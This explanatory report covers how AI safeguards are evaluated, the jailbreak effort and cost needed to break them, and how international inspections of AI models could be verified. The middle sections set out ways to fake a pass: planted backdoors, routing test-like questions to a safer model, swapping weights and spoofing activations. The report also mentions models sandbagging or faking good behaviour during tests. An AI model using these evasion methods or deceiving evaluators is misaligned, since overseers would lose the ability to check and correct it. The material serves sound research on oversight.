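Since nobody can show that a safeguard is unbreakable, evaluators measure how much effort it takes to break. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, describes the safeguards it will use, gathers evidence that they are good enough, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan justify release. AISI recommends that outsiders gather or review some of the evidence.

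Testers can collect evidence for a claim that names the attacker, such as "a beginner with a few months and little money will usually fail". That claim can be true even if some experts succeed, whereas "no user can get help with a cyberattack" is false as soon as one person gets that help. Naming the attacker also requires the developer to say how much protection is enough, which AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* identifies as the main difficulty in using test results to make decisions.

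By this measure, some safeguards have improved. AISI's experts needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model and several hours in another released six months later, about a fortyfold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

Safeguards have improved only in the areas a company chooses to defend. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reports needing about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributes the gains to the companies' effort and investment, not to the models' greater capability. A developer that claims its safeguards hold should therefore specify which kinds of requests the claim covers.

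FAR.AI also measures effort in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The cost differed more than a hundredfold between models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

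Whether $14,000 is enough depends on the attacker. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes a beginner with less than $30,000. Some such beginners could pay more than $14,000, and FAR.AI's tests do not show what they would get for it. A group sharing the cost could spend even more.

### How added effort lowers expected harm

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues estimates harm from the effort needed to get past a model's safeguards. Experts first write a set of requests that a real attacker would need to make. Testers then try to get the model to answer each one, and the developer records how many they have succeeded with after each hour of work. The developer also scores each answer by how close it comes to what a model without safeguards would give. The testers should be more skilled than real attackers and be paid large sums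 for succeeding.

The developer tells testers when it would have banned their accounts, but leaves the accounts open so that testing can continue. It adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

Expected harm per year is then

*R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

where *a* is the number of people who make a serious attempt each year, *D* is the damage if one succeeds, *f(t)* describes how long people are willing to keep trying, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*. Safeguards enter through *p*. If an attacker needs *w* months of useful work to reach some chance of success with an unprotected assistant, and *e* further months to evade the safeguards along the way, then the same chance takes *w + e* months with the protected one. Some attackers give up before they get there.

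Suppose 100 people a year make a serious attempt, and the safeguards triple the time they need. The figures in this example are invented.

| Time the person will give | People | Chance of success, no assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 10 | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.13** | **0.86** | **0.18** |

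With the safeguards in place, someone who gives up after three months gets only one month of useful work done, so the chance of success falls from 1% to 0.1%. Someone who keeps going for a year gets four months of useful work done and has a 1.5% chance of success in this example.

If each success causes $1 billion of damage, the unprotected assistant adds $730 million a year to the harm that would have happened anyway (0.86 − 0.13 = 0.73 successes), and the protected one adds $50 million. A developer whose limit is $100 million could release the protected model even though every attacker can break its safeguards eventually. Tripling the time removes about 93% of the added harm because most people give up before they succeed.

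The estimate holds only while evasion stays slow. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that makes it instant, the added harm returns to a rate of $730 million a year. One such month in an otherwise normal year would bring the total to about $107 million, slightly over the limit. That total is too high if attempts take months, because an attacker can make only partial progress before the developer responds. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. They therefore propose that the developer keep testing after release and commit to fixing any problem within one month, by restricting access to the model if necessary.

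A claim that safeguards hold against determined attackers should cover how quickly they are repaired as well as how hard they are to break. A filter that takes 30 hours to break and a day to repair may protect better than one that takes 100 hours to break but that nobody monitors.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The most uncertain inputs are how many people attempt such attacks and how soon they give up, and no inspection of an AI model will reveal either. Developers can choose pessimistic values, but overly pessimistic ones will lead them to judge models unsafe that are safe enough.

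The method suits projects that take weeks or months and many requests, as making a biological weapon probably would. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to apply where a few requests could cause great harm, or where the harm would come before the developer could respond. Some cyberattacks may fit that description. An attacker with one afternoon's access to a very capable model might find and exploit a serious software flaw, and repairing the safeguard within a month would be too late. For a model at OpenAI's Critical level, restricting who can use the dangerous capability at all would be safer than relying on how long a jailbreak takes.

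The safety case also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it will in use. Clymer and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. That argument will weaken as models improve. They also think it unlikely that a misaligned model's goals would include helping beginners cause mass harm.

The other assumption is that the safeguards stay switched on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters for biological weapons had been off for eleven months on 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the same risk report, the company raised its rating of weapons risk from February's "very low" to "low", as the commentator Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Finding the gap required checking which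 conversations the filters were running on. Months of expert attacks on the filters would not have revealed it, and neither would a perfect understanding of Claude's activations.

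## What must inspection withstand when the inspected state may be cheating?

Anthropic itself disclosed that its filters had been off, but a state that broke an agreement to limit AI would try to hide the breach. It would be well placed to do so, because it trains the model, holds the weights and may own the computers used for the inspection. Even a state that kept every promise would want to keep its secrets from inspectors.

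### How a state could fake a pass

A state could deliberately do what Amodei warns developers against and train its model until a copy of the inspectors' probe found nothing. It could also plant a backdoor, a hidden response to an input that only the state knows. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, malicious training data could create backdoors that undermine safety tests. A cruder method, which needs no special training, is to have the program that runs the model send any question that looks like a safety test to a safer model.

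Showing inspectors a different model from the one in use may be easier still. Two files of weights look alike to a person, so inspectors would compare their hashes. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a file, and changing even one weight changes the code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a scheme in which a protected part of the chip running the model calculates a hash of the model and its program during the inspection, and signs it with a secret key. The chip does the same when the model is in use. If the two hashes match, the state ran the same model both times.

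Inspectors cannot use matching hashes to detect another model on computers they have never seen. The method can also raise false alarms, because developers often change a model between outside testing and release, and any change produces a new hash. A secure record of every change could show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one, but even a slight change may disable a safeguard.

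Hashes and activations both come from a chip that the state controls. If the state extracts the chip's secret key, it can sign any hash. If it alters the software that records activations, it can feed the inspectors' probe activations saved from a harmless model. The state may even have designed the chip. Inspectors could take a random sample of chips, remove their layers one at a time, scan each layer with an electron microscope and compare the result with the declared design.

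The security record of existing hardware is mixed at best. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security module in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after making the chip. Replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

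Inspectors would have to trust the chip, the software and the identity of the model before they could trust an interpretability reading. They could avoid much of this by running the model on their own computers, but the state would have to let the weights out of its control.

### What an honest state needs to hide

The information that would convince an inspector is often sensitive, or hard to separate from sensitive information. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model, and anyone who can read the training code learns a good deal about how to build the next one. Brundage and colleagues call this problem the transparency-security trade-off, a term from arms control research.

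One proposed solution is a small computing centre that both sides can secure. The inspectors supply the chips, guard them and run the tests, while the inspected state controls what leaves the building. It can block radio signals, search people on their way out and release only a result such as "pass" or "fail". A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each contains 1.6 trillion bits, so a thousand such results would reveal only a tiny fraction of the model. They could still reveal a particular secret, such as whether the state had trained the model on a certain kind of military data. The state would therefore want a say in which kinds of test are run as well as how many results are released.

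Inspectors must also keep their questions secret, because a state that knew them could train its model to answer them. In principle, a protected area on a chip can run a test without showing the weights to the inspectors or the questions to the state. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this as nearly solved in theory for basic tests, but existing chips may not be secure enough to keep out a hostile state. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried such an arrangement with software from OpenMined, which builds privacy tools, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials have used only small systems not in commercial service.

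Secrecy would hamper interpretability more than it would hamper ordinary testing. An inspector who receives only a pass or fail result cannot use a model's features to decide what to ask next, as AuditBench's investigator sometimes did. Fixed tests protect the state's secrets best, but they detect only what their designers thought of. Human inspectors could see more if they volunteered to live on the site and had limited contact with their own government.

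The two sides could also use an AI inspector, because they could wipe its memory afterwards. But each government would first have to be confident that the inspector had no backdoor or hidden objective, which is the kind of question the inspector was meant to answer about the inspected model.

### What arms control treats as good enough

Arms control has never required inspectors to catch every violation. When the US Senate considered the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the arms control adviser Paul Nitze defended a standard of effective verification. Under this standard, the United States had to be able to detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit.

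The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for material lost in the process. That amount is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Inspection planners then choose a probability of detecting the loss of that amount. The IAEA has traditionally treated 90% as a high detection probability and 20% as a low one. Even a modest probability can deter a state that has a lot to lose if inspectors catch it.

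Once the quantity is fixed, inspectors can work out how much they have to check. Suppose a store holds 200 containers with 1 kg of plutonium in each. To obtain 8 kg by emptying whole containers, a state has to empty eight. Inspectors who open 50 containers at random have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the eight, but if they open only six, the chance is just over 20%. If a single container held enough for a bomb, they would have to open 180 to reach 90%.

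A forbidden model resembles the single container, because the state needs only one copy and could keep it on any computer it owns. Most proposals for verifying an AI treaty therefore focus on training, which occupies many chips for a long time.

### A significant quantity for a model

Computing is the nearest equivalent to plutonium because chips are bulky and specialised, and inspectors can count them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* defines large-scale work as occupying thousands of high-end AI chips for several months. A treaty might set its threshold at hundreds of thousands of chips, since developers of the most advanced models were already approaching that scale in early 2025.

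The computing power needed for a given ability falls as algorithms improve, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays much the same. If the computing requirement halved every year, a threshold set at today's level would be eight times too high after three years, so no fixed threshold could work indefinitely. At best, inspection could cover the newest and most capable models while governments prepared defences against what those models can do.

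A state that copies a model still has the original, so inspectors can't detect the copying by looking for a shortfall, as they can when a state diverts plutonium. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone carrying the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, which uses no computing that an inspector could find missing from the accounts.

A treaty could instead define the significant quantity by ability, for example as any model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. This is closer to what governments fear, but inspectors would have to test for the ability, and a state could train its model to fail the test. Since computing is better for finding violations and ability for judging whether they matter, a workable treaty would probably use a computing threshold to decide which models inspectors examine and an ability threshold to decide what the state may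 do with them.

Even enforcing the computing threshold requires very accurate accounting of chip use. Suppose a state has a million AI chips, and inspectors can explain 95% of their working time. The unexplained 5% is equivalent to 50,000 chips, ten times the number needed for a forbidden 5,000-chip run. To rule out that run, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.5% of the time.

Honest records do not always add up. Developers often repeat calculations to save memory, so a training run declared as 10<sup>25</sup> operations might use 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A cheating state could hide other work by falsely claiming this kind of repetition. If the totals do not match, inspectors could ask for an explanation, investigate the site, demand more intrusive checks and, in an extreme case, ask the state to switch off the chips in the meantime.

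Inspectors can check a declared training run by sampling. The state saves copies of the model at intervals during training. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and compare their results with the state's. If the record has 1,000 intervals and 100 are false, repeating 22 gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one. But a state could join parts of different training runs so that only the interval containing the join is false. Repeating 22 intervals would then find it about 2% of the time. Inspectors would also need a test that uses little enough compute to run on every interval, such as checking for a sudden jump in the weights. Researchers have done only limited testing of such defences.

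### Which rules would require a reading of internals?

Many possible rules on AI do not concern what goes on inside a model. For others, inspectors would need the weights, but only to run the model or confirm its identity. The last column of the table shows where inspectors might have to interpret a model's weights or activations.

| Rule | What inspectors would check | Need to interpret internals |
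|---|---|---|
| No more than an agreed number of AI chips | The manufacture, ownership and location of chips | No |
| No training run above an agreed size | How the chips spent their time | No |
| Users receive the model that the state declared | A sample of answers, by running the declared model again | No |
| No training on weapons data | The data, and whether training really used them | No |
| No release of a model with a dangerous ability | Tests of the declared model | Perhaps, if the model may underperform on purpose |
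| Models refuse to help anyone break the treaty | Whether the refusal holds in situations nobody has tested | Yes, for a strong assurance |

Inspectors might enforce the second rule without reading any code. During training, thousands of chips must exchange large amounts of data about weight changes, while chips that answer users' questions can work in much smaller groups and send out little more than text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests putting fast connections inside groups of, say, 128 chips and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors would then make sure that nobody replaced the slow connections. The method could fail if developers learn to train large models over slow connections.

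The rule on weapons data is hard to check because a state could disguise the data, for instance by encoding the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms as something else. Inspectors would look for unusual statistical patterns in the data and ask where it came from. They would be examining the data rather than the model, so a better understanding of the model might help but would not be essential.

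Tests for dangerous abilities may require more access, because inspectors might need to train the model further or examine its internals to find out whether it could do better than it did. For the last and most demanding rule, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that states might build models that follow agreed principles, such as refusing to violate international agreements. Developers could probably do this for systems like those of 2024 after a few years of research, but for much more capable systems it may be as difficult as alignment in general. Inspectors would then have to verify the same claim of absence as a developer trying to clear its own model, but the developer might be helping the model to deceive them.

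*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work took place, that it followed the agreement's rules, that the declared chips did no other large-scale work, and that the state has no large hidden collection of chips. A rational state that wants to cheat will do so in whichever way inspectors are least likely to detect. If they would catch declared work that broke the rules 99% of the time but would find hidden chips only 20% of the time, the state will hide chips, and the chance of catching it is about 20%.

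Interpretability would help mainly with the second task. Even a perfect reading of every declared model would leave the overall chance in this example at 20%.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent ways to carry out the tasks. Three use equipment: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors, and a state would struggle to keep a secret among so many people. But the state could limit the project to a small, closely watched team, and AI may reduce the number of people the project needs.

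### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Where a treaty does require inspectors to interpret a model, they face a mathematical obstacle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) considers a dishonest supplier who trains a classifier for a customer. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. The supplier wants to be able to change the decision on any application by slightly altering the application, without the customer finding out.

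One of their theorems applies to any classifier, if the customer can only submit inputs and see the results. The customer cannot find any input on which the honest and backdoored versions differ in a practical amount of time. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which much of computer security already relies on. The theorem does not rule out that a customer who examined the network itself would find the backdoor.

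Another theorem rules out that possibility for networks trained with a method called random Fourier features. The supplier draws the numbers in the first layer at random, and training adjusts only what comes after it. Even if the customer has the complete network and all its training data, no practical test for a backdoor can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is too hard to solve in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple type of random network built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. That proof assumes that certain faint patterns in noisy data are too hard to find. Researchers consider both assumptions plausible, but nobody has proved them.

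If the assumptions hold, better interpretability would not help with those networks, because probes, sparse autoencoders and any future tool that runs in a practical amount of time all count as tests under the theorem.

The theorem about full access does not cover large language models, because training adjusts their weights in every layer. It therefore leaves open whether a state could hide a backdoor equally well in one. The theorem also concerns the best possible backdoor, and a state might plant a worse one that inspectors can find. It does not apply to a hidden objective that shapes a model's ordinary behaviour, because the backdoored networks in the theorem behave normally until someone supplies the trigger.

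A treaty could avoid part of the problem by having inspectors check the training as well as the finished model. In the backdoor construction for random Fourier features, the supplier follows the training method and tampers only with the random numbers. That backdoor would be impossible if the supplier could not choose or alter those numbers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists random starting weights that inspectors can verify as one defence against faked training records. A state could still try to plant a different backdoor through the training data.

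Inspectors may also be able to check a record of work that the model has already done, which is easier than certifying that the model has no backdoor. Certification requires them to rule out a trigger among all possible inputs. For past work, they only need to know whether a backdoor affected much of it, so they can sample the inputs that the state actually used. This would not show that the model is safe to use in future.

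### Audits that assume deception

The four AI Assurance Levels show how much more an auditor needs when the company being audited may be lying. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 when each level might be ready.

| Level | What auditors would have | Deception that could still succeed | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks or months of testing from outside, and some internal documents | Any intentional concealment | Already possible |
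| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work, partial access to internals, sample records and staff interviews | Long-running concealment, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years of monitoring, all weights, and authority to examine anything | Compromised monitoring equipment or chips, or collusion among several parties | Possibly early 2027, if large investments begin soon |
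| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion, or unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027, on the same condition |

At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves and check that the model they examine is the one in use. They could catch carelessness or a company that reported only its best test results, but they still assume that nobody is deceiving them. An AAL-3 audit would expose most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues think that someone who expected the company to exploit every chance to cheat would not rely on it when the stakes were very high.

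They call AAL-4 "treaty-grade" because its conclusions should hold even if well-funded opponents seek every opportunity to cheat. They drew on arms control because auditing had no settled definition of "very high assurance". They suggest that governments might need this level to verify cooperation between the United States and China on basic AI safety and security standards. An AAL-4 audit should detect hidden training runs, even fairly small ones, and copies of a model that the company runs with its safeguards removed.

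At AAL-3, auditors would already have every model's weights and comprehensive interpretability research. AAL-4 mostly adds ways to check that the evidence is genuine. Auditors would take apart a sample of chips to look for tampering, arrive at sites with little or no notice, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing. Several teams would use different tools and sources, so that one trick would be less likely to fool them all.

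The dates for the top two levels look optimistic. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, published in November 2024, says tamper-resistant devices that monitor AI chips would take two to five years to develop, so they would be ready between late 2026 and late 2029. Governments would then have to agree on a design and install the devices in large numbers.

A treaty would also have to cover more than companies, because a state could run a forbidden project in a military laboratory. To find it, inspectors would depend on records of where chips went and on intelligence agencies, which have often given the IAEA information about nuclear violations.

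### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have discussed AI risks for several years without agreeing on a limit that would need this kind of verification. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

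That November the two governments did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Inspecting a model would not verify this promise, because the promise concerns what people connect the model to.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced further talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House said that the talks, which it calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, would convene by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's Foreign Ministry said that they would cover the risks and benefits of AI (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*). These arrangements set no limit on models, and neither government is reported to have proposed inspections under them.

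Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the United States and China to work on notifying each other of AI incidents rather than on comprehensive AI rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He suggests an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger.

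Such a channel needs much less verification than a limit on models. A government that receives a warning can check its own computers for an attack, though it cannot tell whether the other side has reported every incident. Secrecy is still a problem, and Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the US-China relationship can support now. Verifying a limit on AI would require considerably more cooperation. Most proposals begin with tracking AI chips, and the Chinese government already sees US controls on those chips as an attempt to hold China back.

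## What must an explanation given after a harm achieve?

Explaining a harm is in some ways easier than clearing a model, because the investigator knows which output to explain and can often run the model on the same input again. In the earlier example, a model recommended a dangerous dose of a drug. The patient blames a flaw in the model's training, while the developer blames a clinic's instructions. The patient only has to show that the flaw is the more likely cause, so evidence could win the case even if it were much too weak to prove that a model has no hidden objective.

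The patient's expert must name the cause of this one answer, but the developer's expert can run the same model and look for a different cause.

### What a rerun can show

Language models choose words partly at random, so one rerun proves little. Suppose the developer's expert runs the patient's question 100 times with the clinic's instructions and 100 times without them. The model recommends the dangerous dose 40 times with the instructions and 10 times without. If the instructions never prevent a dangerous answer, about 30 of the 40 would not have occurred without them, so the chance that this patient's answer depended on the instructions is about 75%. Some American courts have reasoned the same way about diseases blamed on a chemical, concluding that if exposure more than doubles the risk, it is more likely than not the cause of a given case.

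The patient's expert could instead compare the model with an earlier version trained without the suspect data. Under the same instructions, that version might recommend the dangerous dose only 5 times in 100. By the same reasoning, the chance that the answer depended on the flawed training would be 35 in 40, or 88%. Both experts can be right, even though their figures add up to more than 100%, because most of the dangerous answers needed both the instructions and the flaw.

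The developer's test is much easier to run. Anyone with the model can delete some instructions, but to isolate the effect of training data, an expert needs a second version that differs only in those data. Such a version rarely exists, and training one can cost millions of dollars. Even the developer's test might give different rates depending on whether the expert replaces the deleted instructions with neutral text, another clinic's instructions or nothing.

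### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can be plausible without accurately describing what caused the output. If a patient asks a model why it recommended a dose, the model might reply that it took the patient's weight into account. The reply sounds sensible, but it is generated text, not a record of the calculation. An expert can test the explanation by halving the weight given to the model. If the recommended dose stays the same, the explanation is probably false.

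Explanations based on a model's internals can mislead in the same way. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability illusions" for plausible explanations that fail on broader or deliberately altered data. Other common mistakes it lists include showing only favourable examples and never checking whether a method finds equally neat patterns in a random network. Researchers also sometimes rely on correlations without changing anything inside the model to test them.

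Activation patching is one way to run that last test. An expert could run the model on the patient's question with and without the clinic's instructions, copy one component's activations from the first run into the second, and measure how far the dangerous answer returns. A large effect is evidence that the component helped cause the answer. But the result depends on which two prompts the expert compares and how they measure the effect. Lan and colleagues warn that switching between two common measures can change which components look most important.

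### How the owner of a model can choose the explanation

Engineers debugging their own model all want the most accurate explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan to a customer who suspects discrimination would prefer an explanation the customer cannot contest. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that the bank can get such an explanation without lying, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision and different methods give different answers that are all defensible.

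In an invented example, a lender gives applicants one point for each €1,000 of annual income, subtracts 20 points if they live in a certain district, and lends to anyone with at least 30 points. It refuses an applicant who earns €40,000 and lives in the district, because she has only 20 points. A popular method called SHAP explains such a score by comparing the applicant with a reference group. For a model that simply adds points, SHAP subtracts the group's average points for each item from the applicant's points for that item.

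| | Applicant | Average of all successful applicants | Average of successful applicants from her district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for income | 40 | 42 | 60 |
| Points for district | −20 | −2 | −20 |
| Total | 20 | 40 | 40 |

The applicant is 20 points below the average in both comparisons. When she is compared with all successful applicants, one in ten of whom lives in her district, her income accounts for 2 of those points and her address for 18. When she is compared only with successful applicants from her district, her income accounts for all 20. Both calculations are correct, so a lender that wants to avoid discussing the district can use the second and say that it compared her with similar applicants.

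The lender could instead give a counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would have altered the decision. The applicant would have got the loan if she had either earned €10,000 more or lived elsewhere, and the lender can choose which of these to tell her.

Bordt and colleagues found the same freedom in real data. On a standard set of German credit records with 20 items of information per person, a common type of model allowed more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. They also used four methods to explain one prediction about a person's income, and the results differed on which items mattered most. Two models for predicting diabetes agreed on 94% of cases, but their explanations could differ even where their predictions matched. A company could therefore pick the model with the more convenient explanations before anyone complains.

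Their advice to an outside examiner who can query the model is to ignore the owner's explanations and test the decisions directly. In the loan example, the examiner could change only the applicant's address, which would show that the district made the difference. This works well if the examiner already suspects something. Otherwise, an explanation may still suggest what to test, as the sparse autoencoder's features sometimes did for AuditBench's investigator.

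The experiments by Bordt and colleagues used tables of data about people and medical cases, not language models. A language model's owner probably has more explanations to choose from, since the model has many more inputs and internal parts to blame.

### What European law requires

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness. If a decision significantly affects someone, and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can require the organisation that used the system to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That organisation may know much less about the model than its developer. The article does not specify how to check that an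 explanation is faithful, so either of the lender's explanations might satisfy it.

Developers of high-risk systems have a separate duty to prepare technical documentation. Annex IV of the Act requires them to describe the system's "general logic" and to assess the technical measures people need to interpret its outputs. This documentation is for regulators and the bodies that certify products. It concerns the system in general, so a developer could comply fully without explaining any particular answer.

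In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act but did not change the wording of Article 86 or Annex IV. It lets small and medium-sized firms, and those slightly larger, provide the Annex IV information on a simplified form. It also postpones the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

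The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* points out that the amendments change only the dates they specifically address. Article 86 therefore keeps its original date of 2 August 2026. However, the rules that define a high-risk system have been postponed, and it is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right before those rules apply.

People affected by certain automated decisions already have a right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in a case concerning the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure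 and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The words "actually applied" come closer than anything else in these texts to requiring a faithful explanation. But the court also suggested that it might be enough to tell customers how far a change in their data would have altered the result. The lender in the example could try to meet that standard by mentioning income and leaving out the district.

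The patient would probably rely on the revised Product Liability Directive instead. It applies to products, including software, that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Individuals can claim for death, injury, and damage to property or data, but not for losing a loan. They must prove the product was defective and the defect caused the harm, although courts can presume either or both in some circumstances.

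A court will presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required. It will also presume one if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If the claimant has established a defect and the harm is typical of such a defect, the court will presume that the defect caused the harm.

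Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who could prove the causal link only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The patient might therefore win without any interpretability evidence.

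The developer can rebut these presumptions and may want a technical explanation to do so. It also owns the model, so it is in the position Bordt and colleagues warn about. A court could reduce the problem by letting the patient's expert run further tests. Showing that the clinic's instructions also contributed would not be enough, because the directive does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person when a third party helped cause the damage.

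### What an American court asks about a method

In US federal courts, a judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert's opinion. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions that a judge may consider:

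- Can the method be tested, and has anyone tested it?
- Have other specialists reviewed it?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Are there standards for using it?
- Do specialists generally accept it?

No single answer decides the matter. Some state courts, including New York's, rely mainly on general acceptance.

The rerun of the patient's question would probably do well on these questions. A jury can understand it, the other side can repeat it, and the expert can calculate the uncertainty in the rates. A deception probe has a known error rate, but that rate was measured on answers other than the one in dispute. Experts who rely on circuits have a harder problem, because nobody has an independent record of the correct circuit in a commercial model. Researchers can still measure whether different analysts would agree.

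### Would a second expert agree?

Published work gives some reason for doubt. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later found that both were partly correct and that their results could not be compared because their methods differed. A court that heard only one of the first two papers would have had no obvious reason to reject it.

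Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured disagreement much more systematically. The study used GPT-2 small, an old 12-layer language model, and one well-studied task, completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. To find the circuit responsible, an analyst has to choose, among other things, how to disable parts of the network, how to measure whether the rest can still do the task, and how well it has to do it. Mahale took the options from published software and ran 15,840 combinations of them.

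Only 7,561 combinations produced a usable circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement, like one a developer might include in its Annex IV documentation, describing which layers contributed most and how widely the circuit was spread. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) described a widely spread circuit relying mostly on early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) described a sparse circuit relying mostly on late layers.

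The disagreement was substantive, since the typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. When Mahale standardised the most influential choice, the measure of performance, the share of conflicting pairs fell to 59.4%. The share was still 27.1% when the statements mentioned only the layers and the circuits compared were of equal size. Random circuits of equal size disagreed more often (38.2%), so the methods do find something real about the model.

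A lawyer could make good use of these figures in cross-examination. Of the usable combinations, 43.6% pointed to late layers and 47.9% to early ones. An expert who wanted to blame late layers and tried five combinations at random would have a 94% chance of finding at least one that pointed to them, and an opponent who preferred early layers would have a 96% chance of doing the same. If only one of the nine statements that appeared is correct, at least 58.9% of the usable combinations give a wrong one, which is a poor answer to the question about error rates.

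Mahale proposes that companies file a statement only if a large majority of defensible analyses produce it. The loosest version of the rule requires 80% agreement, about twice what the most common statement achieved, and the strictest requires 95%. A regulator or a court could apply this rule without deciding which analysis is right.

The study has one author and covers one small model and one task. Nobody knows whether the disagreement would be larger or smaller in a modern commercial model. Mahale had planned a test on a second model but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026. More than half of the combinations produced nothing usable, and 52% of the rest relied on the same measure of performance. The calculation also gives every combination equal weight, although specialists might agree to reject many of them.

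Most courts also need a different kind of statement. A patient has no use for knowing which layers produced the answer. Experts might agree much more often on whether the clinic's instructions made the dangerous answer more likely, but Mahale did not test such claims.

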